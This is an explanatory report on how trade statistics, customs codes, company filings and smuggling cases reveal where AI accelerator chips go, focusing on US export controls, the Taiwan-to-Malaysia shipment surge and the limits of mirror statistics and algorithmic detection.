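# What trade, customs and smuggling records show about where AI chips go

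## How AI chips reach their buyers, and which sales are restricted

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best-known accelerators come from Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California. Its data-centre sales reached $107.6 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's digest of the company's filing. Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for sales of the more powerful accelerators to China. Such rules, called export controls, forbid sending listed goods to certain places, users or uses without permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the US controls.

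No public register shows where AI chips are, so anyone tracking them has to use records that companies, customs offices and courts make for other purposes: national trade statistics, customs entries for single shipments, chip companies' reported revenue by region, and the files of smuggling investigations. These records cover different stages of a chip's journey from factory to user, so reading them takes some knowledge of that journey.

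### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no factory that makes them. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company does this for Nvidia's leading accelerators. In the next step, called packaging, the foundry or a specialist firm cuts out the processor, joins it to stacks of fast memory and tests the result. A server builder then mounts the finished accelerators, often eight at a time, in a machine with ordinary processors, cooling and network links.

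US rules already apply at the foundry, because a company from a restricted country could order its own AI chips from a factory abroad. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packaging firms. These firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can rebut the presumption by one of several routes. BIS narrowed those routes in November 2026, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is located, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

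The sale of AI chips follows a less orderly path than their physical movement. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, some end customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, and others through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to the final customer. They supply many small resellers around the world.

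Nvidia has less information about buyers further along this chain. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report for the quarter to April 2026, shows that three direct customers together accounted for 54% of revenue. Direct customers include distributors, server builders and cloud companies. For the indirect customers who buy from them, Nvidia gives only estimates, based on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

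Each step leaves a record, though few of them are open to the public:

| Step | Record | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and packaging | Wafer orders, test results, checks on the customer | Designer, foundry and packaging firm |
| Sale or resale | Purchase order, commercial invoice, statement of end use and end user | Buyer and seller; BIS when it reviews a licence |
| Departure from the United States | Electronic export filing | BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs |
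| Transport | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data | Carrier, sender and receiver |
| Entry into another country | Import declaration | That country's customs office; the public mostly sees totals by tariff code |
| Arrival | Receiving report, inventory log with serial numbers | Operator of the warehouse or data centre |
| Rental to a user | Metering and billing data | Cloud provider and its customer |

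A US export filing gives the government the details of each shipment before it leaves the United States. US export law still applies to the chips in a server that is assembled in Taiwan and flown to Malaysia, but that shipment produces no filing because it never passes through a US port. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the US authorities do not publish the filings they do receive, for commercial and national-security reasons.

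Nvidia and the server builders are not legally responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the buyer meant to divert them. A seller who sees a suspicious sign in a transaction must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable too. BIS can fine them itself, but a criminal case needs an indictment and, usually, extradition. Avellar and Grunewald write that US officials may need a formal agreement with a foreign company's government to trace a chip through that company's books. They rate checks on export documents as weak overall, because sellers can forge papers and hide behind layers of companies.

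A single chip can therefore be linked to five countries. Suppose a Taiwanese server builder sells a rack of accelerators to a company registered in Ireland. The builder ships the rack to an installer's warehouse in Singapore, the installer sets it up in a data centre in Malaysia, and the Irish company rents the computing power to a developer in China. An invoice, a customs entry, a company register, an inventory log and a cloud bill would each correctly show a different country. Nvidia's regional revenue figures would not show where the chip went either, because Nvidia assigns revenue to the place where its direct customer has its headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere.

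### H100-equivalents, stocks and flows

AI chips differ so much in computing power that a simple count means little, so researchers convert mixed quantities into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, defines the unit by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. By this measure, 400 A100s, the model before the H100, equal 126 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and network speed, which also affect how useful a chip is.

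A second distinction matters even more for what follows. A compute stock is the AI computing power that exists in a place, or belongs to an owner, at a given date. A flow is the quantity of chips that moves, or that companies sell, during a period. Simple arithmetic connects them:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + arrivals − departures − retirements

Nvidia's quarterly revenue, a month of customs data and a seized consignment all concern flows. Adding up arrivals gives the stock only if no chips leave, wear out or go out of service. By early 2026, American data centres were already retiring some H200s, a model newer than the H100, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran, 2026). A country's stock also depends on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. The rack in the example above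 belongs to Malaysia's stock by location and to Ireland's by ownership, so adding the two lists together counts it twice.

Official records also track shipments better than current stocks. BIS has the quantities listed on licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these show cumulative shipments, not how many chips are in a building today. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. The exception is for approved foreign operators called Data Center Validated End Users, who must keep such logs and report to BIS twice a year.

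### US controls and China's own restrictions

Early US measures dealt with chipmaking equipment or with single companies, such as the Chinese electronics group Huawei in 2019. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to all advanced chips with certain technical characteristics. On 17 October 2023 it reinforced these controls with further rules that widened the range of chips needing a licence.

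Nvidia responded by designing the H20, a weaker accelerator that stayed within the limits. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025. That month, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments that no longer had a market.

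The US government relaxed this rule in July 2025, but sales did not recover, because China then restricted H20 imports. By late October 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20 sales under the new licences, according to Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-Q Q3 FY2025* (2025), a summary of the company's filing.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200, which Tang and Tran describe as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. On 13 January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for H200 exports to China and began to judge applications case by case. Applicants must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American customers. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to users in the United States. Buyers must disclose who will use the chips, including remote users. The chips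 must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan, which makes them subject to a 25% import tariff. Some researchers estimated that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s.

Actual sales have been far below that figure. The government granted the first licences in February 2026, for small amounts and named customers. In its report for the quarter to April, Nvidia recorded no revenue from these licences and did not know whether China would let any of the chips in. Chinese authorities reportedly approve foreign chips selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also takes a minimum quantity of domestic ones. In November 2026, according to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China. Licensed quantities are therefore only an upper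 limit on legal sales, which may be close to zero.

On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls again, to countries through which chips might pass. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for advanced accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, which means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared or licensed. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, so an American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

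The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing that BIS never enforced. For tracking chips, the licence applications and exporters' reports from the five countries may prove as important as the restriction. They should show BIS chip flows that it previously had to piece together, although outsiders may not have access to the same information.

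### Diversion, transshipment, offshore purchase and remote rental

Chinese companies come to use American chips in several ways, which differ in legal status and leave different evidence. People often call all of them smuggling in public discussion.

Diversion is illegal under US law. A reseller in a third country might declare itself the final user of a batch of servers, take delivery, and send them on to China without a licence. The third country's trade statistics would show a normal import. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. Sellers there can look for customers fairly openly, which is why journalists have been able to find and interview them.

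Transshipment means moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination. It is often lawful, and companies do it for practical reasons such as warehouse space and flight schedules. The H200 licences even require chips bound for China to travel from Taiwan through the United States. A large flow of accelerators into a trading hub is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing until someone establishes where the goods went next and whether the seller had permission.

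In an offshore purchase, a Chinese company buys accelerators for a data centre outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that exporters already needed a licence, wherever the chips were going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The purchase is legal with a licence, but without one it breaks the same controls as an unlicensed shipment to China. In either case, the chips would not appear in Chinese import data because they never enter the country.

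When chips are rented remotely, no goods move to the user. A developer in China, for example, pays a cloud company for time on accelerators in Malaysia and uses them over the internet. For years US controls did not cover such rentals. BIS concluded in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it repeated that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI therefore leaves rented computing power out of its smuggling estimate.

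The November 2026 rule partly closes the gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. This measure is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that share workloads over a network count as one. An operator that starts renting more than the threshold to these companies after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Operators that already did so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. Morrison Foerster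 calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", so whether rentals before November 2026 were lawful may yet be disputed.

Buyers can switch between these routes. Tang and Tran expect that tighter limits on cloud access could push Chinese firms to buy hardware, in some cases from smugglers, while a freer supply of H200s could reduce their demand for rented capacity. A drop in suspicious shipments might therefore mean that enforcement has improved or that the same users have started renting.

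## National trade statistics: what they count and what they miss

National trade statistics are the easiest of these records to obtain, because nearly every country publishes them monthly, usually for free. They also prompted much of the early public suspicion about Southeast Asia. In spring 2025, charts of Taiwanese exports to Malaysia spread on social media and then through the technology press, and many readers took them as signs of smuggling. How much the charts prove depends on how customs offices produce the numbers.

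### How a server becomes a number

Suppose a Taiwanese company sells a server with eight accelerators to a data centre in Malaysia. Before the server leaves, the company or its customs broker files an export declaration listing the sender, receiver, description, quantity, weight, value, destination and Harmonized System (HS) code, which customs offices worldwide use to classify goods. Officers open only a small share of boxes, so they mostly rely on what the exporter reports.

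When a server arrives in Malaysia, the buyer files an import declaration, which can list both the country of origin, where the server was made, and the country of consignment, from which it was sent. If the server was made in Taiwan and then spent a month in a Singapore warehouse, its country of origin is Taiwan and its country of consignment is Singapore. Import statistics normally use the country of origin. Exporters report the last destination they know of, which in this case may be Singapore.

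The two declarations also give different values. Exporting countries usually record what the goods are worth at their own border, while most importing countries add freight and insurance.

The statistics office then strips out the company names, adds up all declarations with the same code, partner country and month, and publishes the totals. Malaysia takes about three weeks to do this. It marks the newest month as preliminary and revises it later, according to a note in Department of Statistics Malaysia's *External Trade Statistics, Jan 2021 – Dec 2025* (2026). The server is now a small part of one total, and nobody outside the customs office can tell who bought it or whether it held any accelerators.

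### The codes for chips, boards and servers

An HS code has six digits that all member countries share, and each country may add more for its own purposes. The first four digits form a heading. AI hardware falls under three headings, depending on how far someone has assembled it:

| Code | Official category | AI hardware in it | What else is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare accelerator chips | Processors for phones, cars and PCs |
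| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Accelerator boards | Motherboards, cases, consumer graphics hardware |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Some accelerator boards | Many kinds of add-in card |

Nvidia classifies its DGX and HGX servers under tariff code 8471.50 and its accelerators under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Other companies may classify similar goods differently.

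None of these codes isolates AI accelerators, because the Harmonized System sorts goods by what they are and how complete they are, rather than by performance, the criterion export controls use. For example, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (September 2025) placed a graphics unit that sits outside the computer under 8473.30, the same six digits as Nvidia's data-centre accelerators. The system's latest revision took effect in January 2022, before the first controls on AI chips, and the next is due in 2028. Customs offices also have little financial reason to correct wrong codes for computers or chips, since most large trading countries charge no ordinary duty on them.

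The United States has one finer code for exports. Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40*, a page on the US export classification, lists a ten-digit number for "graphic processing units (GPUs)", the type of processor from which most AI accelerators descend. The code counts chips by the piece, but it includes gaming chips and covers only bare chips. Because the counts come from US export filings, they also leave out chips that never pass through a US port.

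Where a country publishes weights, value per kilogram also helps indicate what kind of machines it is importing. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. At $34,000 per chip, it is worth about $2,100 per kilogram, compared with perhaps $600 for a laptop. If a month's imports under one code averaged $1,350 per kilogram and contained only these two products, AI servers would make up half the weight and nearly four fifths of the value. Real codes cover many more products, so a rise in value per kilogram can show that the mix has shifted towards expensive machines, but not how many were imported.

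### The US tariff codes of January 2026

A US tariff produced the closest thing yet to a customs code for AI accelerators. On 14 January 2026, President Donald Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips in the Federal Register proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). To apply the duty, US customs added nine numbers, 9903.79.01 to 9903.79.09, which importers file alongside the ordinary code.

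The first number covers goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 that fall within one of two narrow performance ranges. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* gives the limits:

- total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second; or
- total processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

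The White House named the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as the products it had in mind, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. The H100 falls outside the ranges because its memory is too slow, and the B200 because it is too powerful. The new number therefore isolates two models and leaves out most accelerators in use.

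Seven of the other numbers carry no duty and record the importer's intended use for the goods. One covers US data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. The others cover repairs, research, startups, consumer electronics, industry and the public sector. Since the main domestic uses are exempt, the H200s that are charged the duty should mostly be those passing through American test laboratories on their way to China. The United States often refunds duty on re-exported goods, but the proclamation rules that out. Dividing the duty collected under 9903.79.01 by 0.25 would therefore give a rough value for licensed H200 traffic to China.

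Outsiders cannot easily make that calculation from the usual monthly tables. Importers must report the goods' value under the ordinary code, so totals for 8471.50 still mix H200 servers with everything else. The stated purpose is also only the importer's claim. The numbers apply only to imports into the United States, so they don't cover a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia.

### Re-exports, free zones and Taiwan's place in UN data

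A re-export is a good that enters a country and leaves again more or less unchanged. Countries include re-exports in their export totals, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Singapore and on to Malaysia adds to world exports twice. Malaysia's re-exports of all goods came to 38.2 billion ringgit (about US$9 billion) in December 2025, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics*. That was a quarter of the country's exports and 35% more than a year earlier. Goods in simple transit, which stay with the carrier between two flights, normally appear in neither imports nor exports.

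Free zones, where companies can store or process goods without paying import duty, cause a different problem. Some countries count goods as imports when they enter a zone, while others count them only when they leave it for the domestic market. A rack of accelerators that is stored in a zone and then shipped abroad may therefore appear in the sender's exports but never in the host country's imports.

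Statistics offices may also hide details to protect companies. If one or two firms account for nearly all trade under a code, a published total would reveal their business to competitors. The office can merge the code with others or leave out the partner country. Few companies ship AI servers, so details of trade in them may well be hidden this way.

United Nations trade data include Taiwan, which makes most of the leading accelerators, in an aggregate called "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified" (code 490) rather than listing it by name. BACI, a widely used research dataset that draws on the UN figures, does the same. According to the World Trade Atlas (2026), this aggregate had the largest share of the world's integrated-circuit exports in 2024, at 23.9%, ahead of China at 17.6%, so a search for Taiwan by name misses the largest chip exporter. Researchers who want monthly detail use Taiwan's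 own customs figures, which were the source of the Malaysian story.

### The surge from Taiwan to Malaysia

On 15 April 2025 Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing power, posted that Taiwan's exports of "likely AI chips" to Malaysia were surging. He credited @kakashiii111, an anonymous X user who had charted the Taiwanese data. The user's later figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*, put Malaysia's GPU imports from Taiwan at $1.12 billion in January, $0.63 billion in February, $1.96 billion in March and $2.74 billion in April. The four-month total was $6.45 billion. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts the total for all of 2024 at $4.88 billion.

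The label "GPU imports" is an interpretation, because no Taiwanese code of this kind isolates data-centre GPUs and the figures are Taiwan's exports, not Malaysia's recorded imports.

For March, the earlier Tom's Hardware article gives $1.874 billion for computer systems and $61 million for computer parts. The total of $1.935 billion is within about 1% of the $1.96 billion in the X user's series, so the two sources probably cover nearly the same goods, with slightly different codes included.

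That article also describes the $1.874 billion as covering all of heading 8471, including laptops, and says Taiwan's public tool gives no finer breakdown. But Heim's post refers to "HS84718", which points to subheading 8471.80. The same series was only $3.4 million in March 2023. That looks too small to cover all the laptops, servers and disk drives Taiwan would sell to Malaysia in a month, so the narrower code is more likely. If so, the figures include fewer cheap laptops than the article implies, but still an unknown share of ordinary computer cards.

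TrendForce gives a third figure for computer systems in March, $2.401 billion, up from $161 million a year earlier. The figure is probably for April, because TrendForce published it in mid-May and called it the latest data. A wider set of codes cannot explain the difference, because it would make the figures for both years larger, and TrendForce's year-earlier figure is lower than the $402 million in the Tom's Hardware article.

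All these reports draw on the same Taiwanese customs data, mostly through one anonymous user's charts. Their rough agreement is evidence that they copied the data correctly, but it isn't independent confirmation that the goods were AI chips.

### What $2.74 billion buys, and how much power it needs

A value in dollars says little about computing power until someone converts it into chips. The conversion needs an average price:

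number of chips = value of shipments ÷ value per chip

SoftwareSeni's *Why US AI Chip Export Controls Keep Failing Against Chinese Demand* reports that the import records of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, show $4.6 billion for at least 136,000 GPUs, or about $34,000 each. At that price, April's $2.74 billion would buy roughly 81,000 chips. It would buy about 55,000 of the newer B200 or B300 chips, which cost around $50,000 each according to a Tom's Hardware article on Taiwan's exports to the United States. The number would be lower still if the $2.74 billion also has to cover the rest of each server.

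The next step turns chips into electricity demand:

megawatts = number of chips × kilowatts per chip ÷ 1,000

The power figure for each chip must include its share of the rest of the server. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 per chip, and its B200 server at about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.79 per chip. Cooling and electrical losses add perhaps 30% in a hot climate.

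| | H100 servers at $34,000 per chip | B200 servers at $50,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, April 2025 | 81,000 | 55,000 |
| Power of the servers | 103 MW | 98 MW |
| With cooling and losses | 134 MW | 127 MW |
| Chips, January to April 2025 | 190,000 | 129,000 |
| With cooling and losses | 314 MW | 300 MW |

The choice of chip model changes the estimated number of chips by a third but hardly affects the estimated power, because the newer chip both costs more and draws more electricity. Megawatts are therefore a more reliable unit for comparison with data centres. All the figures assume that all the money was spent on AI servers, and they would be half as large if only half of it was.

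The 2024 shipments, added at the H100 price, bring the total to 333,000 chips and about 550 megawatts over sixteen months. Malaysia was building data centres on that scale. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) reports more than $34 billion of data-centre investment from companies including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. Johor, the state next to Singapore, went from negligible capacity to one of the world's largest emerging AI clusters. By 2025 the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, had signed agreements to supply data centres with several gigawatts. The $11.3 billion of shipments is about a third of Chai's investment total, a plausible share for computing equipment.

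This comparison is weak on timing, because investment pledges and power contracts come years before finished data halls, while servers lose value every month they sit unused. A stricter test would compare each month's chip imports with the data hall capacity that opened in the following quarter. If chips kept arriving faster than capacity opened, they were either piling up in warehouses or going elsewhere.

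### Diversion, data centres or server assembly

The shipments first raised suspicions of diversion because they rose sharply in December 2023, weeks after the United States tightened its controls. US officials were worried and asked Malaysia to track the servers. Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul, told a newspaper that the United States wanted the servers to reach their intended data centres and not "suddenly move to another ship", according to the Taipei Times (2025).

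But tighter controls would have had the same effect on legitimate trade. Chinese companies that could no longer bring the chips home had a reason to rent them in Malaysia, and the data centres that served them had to import the hardware. The peak in spring 2025 could also have been legitimate. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May, and Heim suggested at the time that buyers might be rushing to beat it. Malaysia's central bank governor, Abdul Rasheed Ghaffour, attributed the rise in the country's imports that year mainly to building and upgrading data centres, VietnamPlus reported.

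Server assembly is another possibility. NationGate, a manufacturer in Penang, is the only company in Southeast Asia that builds Nvidia's GPUs into AI servers, according to *Malaysia's AI darling NationGate sees shares tumble after it got raided* (Lim, 2025). (The raid concerned scrap metal, which the company said it has never traded.) Boards that arrive for assembly may leave again, legally, as servers. NationGate's sales rose 720% in 2024 to RM5.3 billion (about $1.2 billion), equal to a quarter of the value of GPU imports reported for that year. Assembly could therefore explain a good part of the flow, but probably not most of it unless customers supplied their own chips. In that case, NationGate's sales would understate the value that passed through its factory.

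Import data after April 2025 favour a temporary rush followed by a change in the kind of goods imported. The data for later months cover broader import categories. Complete servers mostly count as capital goods, which are equipment that businesses use to produce other things, while boards and other components count as intermediate goods. In April 2025 the reported GPU shipments were worth about RM12 billion, half of Malaysia's capital-goods imports, so a collapse or a further surge should be visible in that category. The table combines the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* (2025) for May 2025 with its later releases for August 2025, April 2026 and May 2026. The April 2025 values are calculated from the changes that the department reported a year later.

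| Malaysia's imports, RM billion | Capital goods | Intermediate goods |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 23.6 | 58.2 |
| May 2025 | 22.7 | 65.1 |
| August 2025 | 15.7 | 60.2 |
| April 2026 | 18.7 | 47.2 |
| May 2026 | 18.5 | 74.5 |
| September 2026 | not reported here | 92.1 |

Capital-goods imports fell by a third between April and August 2025 and had recovered only partly by the following spring. The 15 May deadline passed in that period, and in July Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for exports of advanced American AI chips. Either could have reduced imports. Buyers who had stocked up in April would have needed less in August, and the permit rule should discourage people who import chips to re-export them.

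Malaysian trade grew sharply in autumn 2026, mainly in components. Imports of intermediate goods rose 69.6% in the year to September because of parts for machinery and equipment, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *馬來西亞出口首破2,000億令吉，對台灣出口年增175%* (2026). Exports to Taiwan rose 175% to RM21.5 billion over the same period, and electronics were among the main causes. In October, total imports rose 54.4% from a year earlier and exports 61.1%, according to 蕃新聞's *馬來西亞10月出口年增61.1%，貿易順差倍增至418億令吉* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI (2026), had already announced record electronics exports for July, RM32 billion higher than a year earlier.

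This looks like a country with a growing role in making AI hardware. Parts come in, and chips and equipment go out, much of it back to Taiwan. That growth also makes the trade figures harder to use for detecting diversion, since a larger lawful flow of the same goods can hide more diverted shipments.

*Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's exports to the whole world also grew, by 44.2% to $574.3 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and that data-processing machines made up 33.5% of the total. Those machines were therefore worth about $192 billion. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, traces a similar effect in several supplier economies since early 2025. A steep rise in exports to Malaysia is much less remarkable when exports are rising steeply in general. The share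 of Taiwan's server exports that goes to Malaysia would be a better warning sign than the amount.

If the evidence from individual cases is right, some AI chips were diverted through Malaysia. In October 2026 Malaysian authorities stopped $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). An indictment from the same month, summarised in *5G CATS* (2026), alleges that a Californian businessman routed more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore to China. In November the server builder Gigabyte matched the serial numbers of machines reportedly found in Shanghai to its late-2025 shipments to a Malaysian customer, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

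Even the largest of these cases would be hard to see in the monthly totals. The whole $300 million is less than half of the reported GPU imports for the smallest month in early 2025, and those imports tripled from February to March for no known reason. If smugglers had taken a tenth of the January to April shipments, they would have had 19,000 chips, enough for a serious AI cluster, and the rest would still have looked like a building boom. Lawful construction and assembly could plausibly account for a surge of this size in Malaysia, so the surge alone is poor evidence of large-scale diversion, but smaller-scale diversion could easily be hidden in it.

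### Mirror statistics

Every international shipment should leave two entries, one in the exporter's figures and one in the importer's. Mirror statistics are these separate figures for the same trade, set side by side. Economists usually express the difference as a logarithm:

gap = ln(exports reported by A to B) − ln(imports reported by B from A)

If country A reports $100 million of exports to country B, and B reports $80 million of imports from A, the gap is ln(100/80), or 0.22. Equal figures give a gap of zero. A positive gap means that B did not record some of the goods A reported sending, and a negative gap means that B recorded more than A reported. With honest reporting, the gap is usually a little below zero because the importer's value includes freight and insurance. That effect should be small for AI servers because they are worth so much per kilogram.

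Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei made the method famous with *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), a study of "missing imports" in China. Using data from the late 1990s, they compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The gap grew by about 3% for each additional percentage point of Chinese tax on a product, counting tariff and value-added tax together. The gap was also larger where closely related products carried lower taxes, which suggests that importers were relabelling goods as those products.

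The design is persuasive because it relies on how gaps vary with the tax rate, not on the size of any single gap. Delays, freight costs and sloppy record-keeping create gaps everywhere, but there is no obvious reason for those gaps to be larger where tax rates are higher. Fisman and Wei could separate evasion from these other causes by comparing many hundreds of products taxed at different rates.

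AI chips offer no such variety. They fall under a handful of codes, usually free of duty, and the smuggler's aim is to hide the destination, not to save tax. Consider servers that go from Taiwan to Malaysia and then secretly to China. On the first leg both sides may report truthfully, which leaves no gap at all. On the second leg there are several possibilities:

- The smuggler declares nothing in either country. Both records are empty, and there is again no gap.
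- The smuggler declares the servers as electric components in both countries. The gap is zero under the false code too.
- Malaysia records electric components and China records servers. The gap for servers is then negative, because China reports imports that Malaysia never reported as exports.

Only the last of these leaves a visible trace, and ordinary trade can leave the same one. If Taiwanese servers reach Malaysia through Singapore, Taiwan may report exports to Singapore while Malaysia reports imports from Taiwan. This makes the Taiwan–Malaysia gap negative and the Taiwan–Singapore gap positive, although nobody has broken a rule.

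Trade data have worked better for goods that reach Russia through third countries. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by Olena Bilousova and colleagues at the Kyiv School of Economics, uses Russian customs records to track "battlefield goods", the items Western governments most wanted to keep from Russian arms makers. Russia imported about $8.8 billion of these goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Many came through sellers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

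Two advantages made that study possible, and both are missing for AI chips. First, Western governments had defined the battlefield goods by HS code, so the researchers could add up exactly what the sanctions covered. Controlled and uncontrolled accelerators, by contrast, share a code. Second, the Russian importers had no need to hide the goods from their own customs office, and the researchers had obtained its detailed records. China's published totals are much less detailed.

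### Searching trade data with algorithms

Several researchers have tried to find suspicious trade flows automatically, since computers can examine thousands at once. Clustering algorithms group similar flows to establish what normal trade looks like. Anomaly detectors then flag flows with an unusual price, weight or volume. Network methods treat countries or companies as points and the trade between them as lines, which helps to find intermediaries whose imports and exports rise together.

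*Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025) combines all three with rules from experts to examine trade in chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data*, applies similar tools to UN data on aluminium from 2020 to 2024. These tools rank trades that deserve a closer look. The ranking can save inspectors time, but it only identifies unusual trades, which are often legal.

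The claim that these methods work for AI chips has little support. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews twenty ways of controlling AI hardware and rates the analysis of trade data "currently deployable", the top grade for feasibility. Ansari's only evidence is Bin Ramli's *Pattern Recognition of Artificial Intelligence Hardware in Global Trade Data*, which does not demonstrate that trade data can expose hidden supply chains, although Ansari cites it as doing so.

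Bin Ramli reasons, sensibly, that because accelerators need cooling, a country that imports valuable chips without cooling equipment may be passing the chips on. The paper measures chips by the dollar value of imports under heading 8542 and cooling by the weight of imports under heading 8419. Neither code suits the purpose. Heading 8542 covers integrated circuits of every kind but excludes finished boards and servers, the forms in which most accelerators are shipped. Heading 8419 covers machinery that heats or cools materials, including much industrial plant, while data-centre air conditioners and chillers mostly fall under 8415 and 8418.

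The test can also flag legitimate trade. Southeast Asian countries show high chip values and little cooling weight, and Bin Ramli concludes that they package and assemble chips, which is true of Malaysia. So the pattern meant to identify chips passing through to hidden buyers appears just as strongly in ordinary manufacturing. Eastern Europe's fast-growing cooling imports also stood out at first, but a closer look traced them to normal trade with neighbouring countries.

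The paper also estimates how much trade the controls prevented. A model trained on data from before 2023 predicts what the unnamed "Major East Asian Economy", evidently China, would have imported without them, and actual trade was $17.63 billion lower. Bin Ramli attributes the difference to the controls. But the code also covers chips other than AI chips, and a fall in chip prices, weaker demand for phones or more domestic production would also create a shortfall.

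The search for intermediaries is the part most relevant to smuggling. Bin Ramli uses Granger causality, a statistical test of whether past changes in one series help to predict another. If a small country's chip imports regularly rise shortly before those of a large trading hub, the small country might be supplying the hub. The strongest candidates, in West Africa and the Caribbean, score about 0.04, below the paper's own threshold of 0.10 for a meaningful link. The simplest reading is that the test found nothing, but Bin Ramli takes the low scores as a sign that smugglers deliberately spread their purchases over many countries. Under that interpretation, no result could count against the theory, because strong and weak links would both be evidence of smuggling.

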